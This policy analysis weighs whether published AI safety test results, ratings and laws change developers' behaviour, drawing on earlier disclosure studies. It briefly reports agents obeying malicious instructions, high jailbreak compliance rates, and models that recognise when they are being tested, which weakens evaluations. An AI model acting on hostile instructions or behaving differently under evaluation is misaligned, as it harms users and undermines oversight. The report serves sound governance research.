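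When Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the original model averaged the trends there in food-borne and other digestive illness into a single fall of about 5%. Compared with this average, food-borne illness in Los Angeles seemed to have fallen more than expected, and other digestive illness seemed to have risen more than expected. Together, these errors produced an apparent benefit of about 24%. The benefit disappeared once the model allowed each kind of illness its own trend.

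Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

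Ho and colleagues' own figures partly support this reply. When they compared Los Angeles with all of California, kept the original list of illnesses and corrected the model, compulsory grades still appeared to reduce admissions by about 18%. When they added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, the estimate fell to about 10% and was no longer statistically significant.

The outbreak is still the better explanation because it accounts for the fall in salmonella that began before the grades existed. An effect spreading from Los Angeles cannot explain that early fall. Such an effect should also have been weaker in Orange County than in Los Angeles, but salmonella fell twice as fast in Orange County.

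The grades may still have affected health. In a summary of their working paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the better methods would probably miss even a substantial benefit. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year, and a single outbreak could greatly change the total.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue and inspection-score results. The revenue result still suggests that diners used the grades. But without the hospital evidence, Jin and Leslie can no longer rule out lenient inspectors as the reason scores rose. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, also found that New York's inspectors differed enough to make the city's grades unreliable.

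Later work in San Francisco tested whether it matters where people see a score. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp, a review site, began showing the city's hygiene scores, purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with a warning were less likely to get a second one. It seems that people were more likely to use the scores when they saw them while choosing a restaurant.

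### Polluters and their share prices

A 1986 American law required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The government published the first figures, the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989. The reporting rules didn't limit how much a factory could release.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, measured how investors reacted. He used an event study, which compares a company's share price on the day of some news with what it would probably have been without the news. The researcher first uses earlier trading days to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. This gives a predicted return for the day of the news:

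Predicted return = a + b × market return

Here a is the share's usual daily return when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the predicted return.

Suppose a is zero, b is 1.2, and the market rises by 0.5% on the day of publication. The share price should then rise by 0.6%. If it rises by only 0.3%, the abnormal return is −0.3%, so the news appears to have lowered the company's value even though the price went up. For a company worth $2 billion, the loss is $6 million.

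Hamilton found that companies in the inventory had negative abnormal returns on the day the figures came out, with an average loss of $4.1 million. This is a small amount for a large company. Investors may have reacted because they expected lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter laws, even if they didn't care about pollution itself. An event study measures only the reaction to new information, so a notorious polluter's share price might not fall if investors already knew about its pollution.

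Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries did. This is consistent with pressure from investors, but managers may also have been responding to neighbours or to the prospect of regulation.

The method would be hard to apply to system cards because developers usually publish them on the day they launch a model. The share price that day would reflect hopes for the product as well as worries about its safety. An unexpected report from an outside tester on an ordinary trading day would make a better test.

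### Star ratings in England

In the early 2000s, each country in the United Kingdom had the same target for ambulances to reach 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. England included the target in public ratings that gave each health service zero to three stars, and managers of the worst-rated services risked losing their jobs. Wales and the other countries did not use star ratings.

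Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that only England met the target. Services elsewhere missed it by so much that England's system would have publicly rated them as failing. Bevan and Hamblin argue that performance measurement works only if it damages the reputation of those who perform badly.

The comparison shows that setting a target was not enough, but it can't separate the effect of publishing the star ratings from that of threatening managers' jobs, because English managers faced both. The Wisconsin study is better evidence about reputation alone because the Alliance's report carried no formal penalty. Some English services altered their recorded response times, so the true gap between the countries was smaller than reported.

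### System cards and the conditions for an effect

Hibbard and colleagues thought the Wisconsin report probably would not have had its effect unless people across the community saw it, hospitals expected another one, and anyone could tell at once which hospitals were best and worst. The other studies suggest that readers must also be able to act on a score, and that the organisation must care how they react. These are informed guesses, since researchers have seldom changed one condition while holding the others fixed.

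System cards are complex, and each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so readers can't rank the companies as Wisconsin newspaper readers could rank hospitals. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings are easier to understand, but they measure what a model can do rather than how safely the company handles it. A Critical rating for cyber may therefore attract customers, unlike a restaurant's C for hygiene.

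Many readers could act on a card if they understood it. A business that uses models over the internet can often change supplier more easily than a Wisconsin patient could change hospital. But a company that chooses a model with strong protections against misuse in biology mostly protects other people, whereas a diner who chooses a clean restaurant protects her own health. Customer choice is therefore likely to work better against faults that hurt the customer, such as an agent exceeding its instructions, than against help with weapons.

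Even if most customers left a dangerous model, the remaining users could still cause a catastrophe with it. Attackers can read system cards too, and might choose the model with the weakest safeguards.

Developers seem to care what readers think, judging by OpenAI's quick revision of its GPT-6 Astra card and Amodei's account of how companies respond to recruits. But developers write their own cards, while the Alliance rated hospitals and county inspectors graded restaurants. Factories also reported their own emissions, but the law specified which chemicals they had to count. An AI developer worried about its reputation can improve its safety or choose tests that make it look better. Outside groups now also rate the companies, though mostly on their policies and practices.

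Developers usually publish a new card with each major model, which is often enough for them to expect their next model to be reported on too. In Wisconsin, expecting another report may have been enough to influence the hospitals, since they were told one would come in two years but the Alliance never published it. The hospitals could reasonably expect that report to measure the same things, however. AI developers change their tests between models, so a company with a poor result has less reason to expect readers to compare it with the next one.

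Repeated scores also have to be stable enough to trust. Ho and colleagues cite research on grades given to American schools, which at first changed nearby house prices but had less effect over time because the grades varied partly by chance. A safety score based on ten attempts at a task could lose readers' confidence for the same reason.

An outside institute could give every new model the same large set of tests and publish the results in one ranked table. The table would be difficult to keep useful for long, because an AI test can become too easy within months, as AISI's Zero Energy simulation did. Hospitals, by contrast, can compare death rates for decades.

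## Buyers, insurers, investors and public funders of AI

In July 2025, a business choosing between AI models could read a lot about the safety of some and almost nothing about others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared what seven developers had published about their leading models. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models was 122 pages long and included tests of biology, hacking, automated research and deception. OpenAI's card for o3 was about 31 pages, and Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for help with weapons and cyber attacks but gave no figures. xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had published no tests for dangerous abilities.

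All seven companies had customers, so many people were willing to buy without seeing safety results. Others may have gone elsewhere because of the missing tests. To find out, we need cases where new safety information appeared and buyers could respond to it.

### Government tests of DeepSeek

The US government supplied some of the missing information about DeepSeek. At the end of September 2025, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

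The gap between DeepSeek's models and American ones was especially wide in security. *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*, published by BABL AI, a firm that sells audits of AI systems, reports CAISI's figures. Agents running on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to obey malicious instructions, and they went on to carry out simulated phishing and data theft. In jailbreaking tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

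Texas, New York State and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in January and February 2025, more than seven months before CAISI published its comparison. Officials were worried mainly about surveillance and Chinese access to data. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products from its systems. Legislators may have considered CAISI's findings, but that ban depends on who made the product, so a better score would not lift it.

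The effect of safety results on private demand is harder to judge. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025 (Digital Watch, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*). That growth happened before CAISI published its own safety results, so it is not evidence that buyers ignore such results. A fair test would compare later downloads of DeepSeek's models with those of similar Chinese models that CAISI had not examined.

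Even a fall in downloads would not necessarily show that buyers were responding to the safety results. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average for comparable performance, so a buyer might have left DeepSeek to save money. The US government wants American companies to lead in AI, and the Commerce Secretary called reliance on the Chinese models "dangerous and shortsighted," according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Foreign buyers might therefore reasonably want another evaluator to check CAISI's findings.

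### What buyers ask for

Under White House guidance from April 2025, American federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI systems, such as those that help decide who receives a public benefit, before using them. A December 2025 memo, mainly about political neutrality in language models, also instructs agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors, which can include a model or system card. The memo sets no minimum safety score, so a vendor can meet the request with a card that reports worrying results, and the agency decides what to make of them.

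The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is the most prominent dispute over a government AI contract, but it was about terms of use, so it is weak evidence of how the Pentagon treats test results. It does show that a large customer can pressure a developer to loosen its restrictions.

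The government can also stop sales without being a customer. The Institute reports that the Commerce Department ordered the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 under an export-control directive that cited national security. This account does not establish whether the department relied on a test.

Few businesses seem to switch AI suppliers in a given year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that 11% of the companies it surveyed had switched in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. For a company that upgrades this way, a safety result affects the purchase only if it leads the company to switch suppliers or at least delay the upgrade.

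Some indirect evidence suggests that business customers value openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their data, models and customers' use of them. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate buyers may have demanded the information, or these smaller players in the market may have chosen openness to stand out. Amazon also concentrates on business customers, but it scored in the middle.

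### Insurers

An insurer has a stronger reason than most to use test results, because it loses money when it misjudges a risk. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a $10 million loss from an AI system. The insurer needs at least $200,000 a year to cover the expected claim. If passing a certain test meant the chance was only 1%, the insurer could halve the premium, and the customer would be willing to pay $30,000 for the test.

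Insurers would find it hard to know that the test halves the risk. They normally learn this from past claims, but AI systems are too new and change too quickly to have produced many. A popular model could also fail for thousands of customers at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

Some insurers have responded by declining to cover AI-related claims. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion. If an insurer applies such a clause to every customer, even a company with excellent test results loses cover for these claims.

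Some firms sell AI insurance that depends on tests. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI models, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla measures how well a customer's system works at the start, and the policy can pay out if performance later drops. For example, it might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote a safety standard for AI agents and sells insurance linked to audits against that standard.

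These are close to formula links, but both firms profit when customers believe that testing predicts losses, so their statements about it are weak evidence. A comparison of later insurance claims between customers who scored well and those who scored badly would be convincing. The policies mostly cover ordinary business losses, such as those from a chatbot giving wrong answers. A developer facing claims from a catastrophe would need far more cover than they provide. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may not be able to insure itself adequately.

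### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must provide before it sells shares to the public. Risks took up roughly 80 of the draft's 261 main pages, compared with about 38 of 277 in the earlier prospectus from SpaceX, which owns xAI. In the version that Anthropic later filed publicly, they took up 93 of 335 pages.

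Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so lawyers tend to list everything in a prospectus. The finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that sprawling lists are common. A long list therefore doesn't mean the safety tests went badly. But The State of AI, a newsletter, points out that managers are legally liable for what they write in a prospectus. Warnings in a prospectus therefore deserve more weight than the same words in a blog post.

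Several of the warnings concern the tests themselves. Anthropic said that its models' awareness of being tested places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It added that some abilities might be discovered only after release, once they had caused serious incidents. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* also quotes its warning that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company described release as a matter of judgement calls and said it could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict. An investor who believes these warnings should be less reassured by a good result in one of Anthropic's system cards.

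Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and it did not disclose the total. Earlier in September, it had said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in one sample week in July. Such disclosures are rare, though this figure leaves out the computing power used to serve customers. Anthropic wrote that it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI, but also that new models drive its usage and revenue.

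In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by six weeks on its own, so that conclusion was slightly too pessimistic.

The warnings didn't prevent Anthropic from raising $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI. Investors may have paid less than they would have for the same company with better evidence of safety, but nobody can observe that hypothetical price.

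### The rise on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45, on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delays to training and release. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German stock site. Another article on the same site, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), calls Amodei's essay the trigger but concedes that nobody can show it caused the rise.

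An event study, the method used for the polluters' share prices, is of little use here because it works best with a hundred or more earlier trading days. Anthropic had been listed for eleven days, which included only five changes from one closing price to the next. The share opened at $111.50 and ranged between $73.85 and $115.10. It then rose roughly 11% on the last trading day before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

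The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.63% on 30 November. Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved three times as much as the index, the market would explain only about 2 percentage points of their rise, leaving 14 unexplained. But if the shares' daily moves followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10%, which is plausible for those two weeks, a move of at least 14% in either direction would happen by chance about one day in six.

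AI shares were also recovering generally that day after a sharp fall, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends up, led by rebounding Alphabet, other AI stocks*. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes that fall to worries about circular financing, a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia and the results of the midterm elections, none of which had much to do with Anthropic's safety work.

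MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy its shares. There was also speculation that Anthropic's November revenue had beaten expectations, and reports that it would soon announce something about encryption. Shares in Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and don't train frontier models, rose by 11.8% and 10.1%.

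Amodei also announced several things at once. Investors may have liked the proposed laws, which would restrain Anthropic's rivals too, or taken the release pause as a sign that the company felt secure in its lead. Only the pause was based on a reported safety finding, so even a perfect measurement of the day's reaction would not isolate the effect of a test result.

The rise does count against the strong claim that investors severely punish any delay for safety. If the announcement had lowered the share price by 20%, the other news would have had to raise it by about 45% to produce the observed rise. But a small drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

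### Public funders

Governments also give developers and researchers money or time on public computers. The conditions usually concern applicants' plans. The United States opened its pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024 with a call for research on making AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, assess the ethical issues their projects raise, including those involving AI. Neither programme gives a model's safety score a fixed role in deciding awards.

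This is partly because a funder pays before the model exists. The funder could ask for results from the applicant's earlier models, but that would shut out newcomers. It could instead pay in stages and require tests before each payment, which would make the results matter more. But as with the failing clinic, the project with the worst results may most need money to fix the problems.

### Whether rated companies improved

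Investors and buyers who don't want to read system cards can look at ratings instead. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on their risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and other practices. United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* discusses the first edition, from late 2024, in which Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and Meta received an F. The table gives the scores from *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *Summer 2026*, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A).

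| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
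| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 (F) |

Of the seven companies in all three editions, six scored higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, and xAI scored lower. But their average rose from 1.40 in July 2025 to 1.64 in December, then fell to 1.47 in July 2026. Meta was the only company to improve between December and July.

Small changes in these scores mean very little. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points. Each panel member decides how much weight to give each question, and in 2026 the Institute added questions about military use and serious incidents. The panel also considers whether a company returns the Institute's survey, which xAI declined to do for the first time that year, and whether it has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could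 lose marks on either without making its models more dangerous.

The Institute relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies report. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

Companies that improved may not have done so because of the rating. Meta has published a more detailed safety framework, but the Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States.

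The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers better evidence that a rating can change behaviour. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. For the 2024 edition, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and every company rated in both years disclosed something new. On average, a company released new information on 16.6 of the 100 questions. The researchers requested the reports for the index, so it very probably caused many of the disclosures.

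After that gain, the average fell to about 41 in 2025, when the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Those changes explain some of the fall, but companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs revealed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it didn't in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

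Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. If they are right, a rating can get the worst companies to improve to the average without giving any company a reason to go further. A company could also score well by openly describing a dangerous model, because the ranking measures disclosure, not safety.

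### Grades and money raised

Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, before its public offering, according to thezvi. But SpaceX, whose AI business, xAI, has never had a safety grade above D, raised $75 billion in its own offering, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so its investors weren't only judging xAI. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their advertising profits, so the amount they raise from investors is a poor measure of confidence in their safety.

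With only nine rated companies, even a fairly strong pattern could be a coincidence. The correlation between grades and money would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation that strong wouldn't show that investors read the grades. Rich companies can afford more testers and longer system cards. The three companies with the best grades are also among those with the most capable models, so investors who cared only about capability could produce the same pattern.

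Following one company's funding before and after an unexpected change in its grade would be more informative. xAI's fall from a D to an F is the kind of change to look for, but its effect on funding would again be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened to the company that year.

### Whether recruits and customers make rivals copy safety practices

Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top" when rivals copy a practice after hearing recruits cite it as their reason for joining Anthropic. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he describes these effects as very strong.

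Some recruits choose an employer for its reputation for safety. The State of AI cites the Wall Street Journal's account of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 for that reason. He later quit, and said that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. His case supports Amodei's claim about what attracts recruits, but casts some doubt on how much they can rely on a reputation for safety.

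thezvi likes the mechanism but worries about the evidence that recruits provide. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture and may therefore praise its safety practices whatever their real reason for applying. If the candidate repeats this to the companies they turned down, those companies will overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the results are usually good anyway. A rival might indeed adopt a useful safeguard because of a misunderstanding, but it would have little reason to keep it once it learned that candidates cared more about pay or computing power.

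The order of events partly supports Amodei. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, and other leading companies followed with their own, according to Obsolete. But governments were also asking for such policies, and many developers promised to write them at a summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators access like that of employees, but Amodei had made that promise in a widely read essay, so OpenAI may have been responding to the press or to politicians. According to thezvi, neither company has fully delivered this access, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets.

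Companies also copy one another in weakening their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited their competitors. If competition for recruits were as powerful as Amodei says, it should have discouraged this, unless recruits cared little about those pledges.

An independent group could test the claim by asking recruits, once they had started work and no longer needed to impress anyone, why they chose their employer, and then recording which practices rivals adopted. If rivals were quicker to adopt the practices recruits mentioned than comparable ones recruits did not mention, Amodei would have good evidence. For now the claim rests mainly on his own recollection, and he runs the company that benefits if people believe it.

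## Laws that attach consequences to safety test results

Customers and investors can ignore a safety test result, and a company can rewrite its own policy. A law is harder to avoid, but its effect depends on the consequence it attaches to the result. If a law only requires publication, a developer that finds its model dangerous can comply by publishing that finding. If the law requires the developer to follow its own safety framework, the developer must do whatever it promised in the event of such a finding. Only a few laws and proposals allow a test result to block a release against the developer's wishes.

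In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) calls the strictest arrangement "release gate regulation." Under it, a regulator examines independent tests before launch and decides whether to authorise the release. If the tests don't show that the model and its safeguards are acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

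Lawmakers usually decide which models to cover based on how much computing was used to train them. Belfield explains that regulating models by their abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. A simple formula can therefore determine which developers have duties, but someone still has to judge what a bad test result means.

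### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest, among laws in force, to making a model's release depend on safety test results. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

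The Act doesn't say how much risk is too much. The European Commission's voluntary code of practice instead sets out a procedure for developers. The developer first identifies the risks, which must include help with mass-casualty weapons, help with cyber attacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. It tests the model and compares the results with risk tiers it defined beforehand, leaving a safety margin. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

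A developer that finds the risk acceptable may proceed. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risk before going ahead. However, the code lets the developer define the risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The Commission can check the developer's judgement. Developers that follow the code send the Commission's AI Office their framework and a report on each model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict the sale of a model, or have the model withdrawn or recalled.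 It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. The Commission had held the powers for only four months, and it can privately request information or discuss a problem with a company, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence about whether the powers have influenced anyone.

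Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, or sign only part of it, as xAI did with the chapter on safety and security. They must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

The European system depends little on the public reading test results. The reports go to the AI Office, and the code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. If the Commission ever recalls a model because of a test result, it will be using its own power to act on that result, whether or not the public has seen it.

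### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on publication. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

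SB 53 makes a company's voluntary safety promises legally binding, but it doesn't set the danger level at which the company must act. In its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken this law by not following its own framework. That made the ambiguous sentence in the framework a possible legal defence. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

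A law that penalizes companies for breaking their safety commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will prepare one submission for the law and another "for real". A less suspicious explanation is that lawyers want a legally binding document to be narrower and more precise than a statement of the company's aims. Either way, the document a court would enforce may not be the policy that outsiders discuss most.

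The penalty is also small compared with the harm. In the earlier example, a developer that bore only a tenth of the damage would release a model that society would want it to withhold. Suppose the damage were $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage. To weigh the full loss, the developer would have to expect to pay another $900 million if the model proved dangerous. A $1 million fine for violating its framework barely changes that calculation, although the harm to its reputation from a public lawsuit might be greater than the fine.

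Legislators in California and New York have tried to ban dangerous releases. California's SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on releases that would create an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

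Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the ban, a court would have had to decide what risk was unreasonable, and a company with an alarming test result would have had to explain why releasing the model was reasonable. Under the final law, the company mainly has to explain whether it followed its own policy.

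Illinois's legislature passed SB 315, a frontier AI safety bill, in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related statutes. It describes a federal bill that would have overridden such laws and stopped states from adding duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting.

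California may go further. On 16 November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations that would let state officials halt a model immediately, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the model would stay off in the meantime. The state legislature would first have to create this power.

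### The White House accord and federal testing

The federal government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

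Under the accord, an auditor who finds a serious problem can embarrass the company, but the accord itself creates no legal penalty for releasing the model anyway. Amodei welcomed such initiatives but argued that one company backing away from its commitments would be enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

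Federal testing before release began in a similar way. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major models before and after release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269 page Great American AI Act* (2026).

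Critics usually complain that this testing is hidden. CAISI published detailed scores for DeepSeek's models, but the public learns about its work on unreleased American models mostly from the developers. For example, OpenAI chose when to describe the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Outsiders often can't tell which models the government has tested, what it found, or whether the developer changed anything.

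Some secrecy makes sense because a full report on how a model helped with a weapon could help an attacker, and because companies may share more if they know the results will stay private. But the government could publish which models it tested, when it tested them, and whether it had objected to a release, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 in June. Without a public account of the department's evidence, other developers can't tell what test result would lead to the suspension of their own models.

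### Amodei's proposal

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that policies such as transparency laws "are not enough". His November essay outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before new models help build their successors, and a rule for pacing frontier AI development.

The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as public release, closing a large gap in most existing rules. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, according to InfoCom. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the government could block a model it judged unsafe. An agency could extend the 60-to-90-day waiting period.

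The pacing rule, the most ambitious part, would let the government block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei would also consider capping the computing power companies use for AI research and development, but prefers blocking because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is justified.

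Amodei's preference for the pacing rule over a fixed cap makes sense if the aim is to give test results influence. A fixed cap slows a company with excellent safeguards as much as one with poor safeguards, whereas under the pacing rule the first could continue and the second would have to stop. But Amodei's outline does not set the hardest numbers, which are where the capability limits lie and how much safety progress matches a given gain in ability.

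### Too weak or too strict

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposal would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing in it "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating". The earlier calculation about Anthropic's 14-day wait supports his view of the waiting period. A company that waits 90 days to use a new model loses about nine days of work at the old pace if the model makes research 10% faster, and about 45 days if it makes research 50% faster. The wait gives people time to study the model, but it doesn't slow the company much. Yoon's objection is less convincing against the pacing rule, which could stop a project if the regulator set the limits low enough.

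Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to regulating models case by case. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose, so a company could continue acting dangerously with official approval.

Safety tests are weak, but the effect of a law that relies on them depends on who has the burden of proof. When a test is too poor to show whether a model is safe, the model can be released if the regulator must prove danger, but not if the developer must prove safety. Congress could therefore write a strict law around weak tests, though it would block many harmless models. Amodei's phrase about matching safety progress could support either rule.

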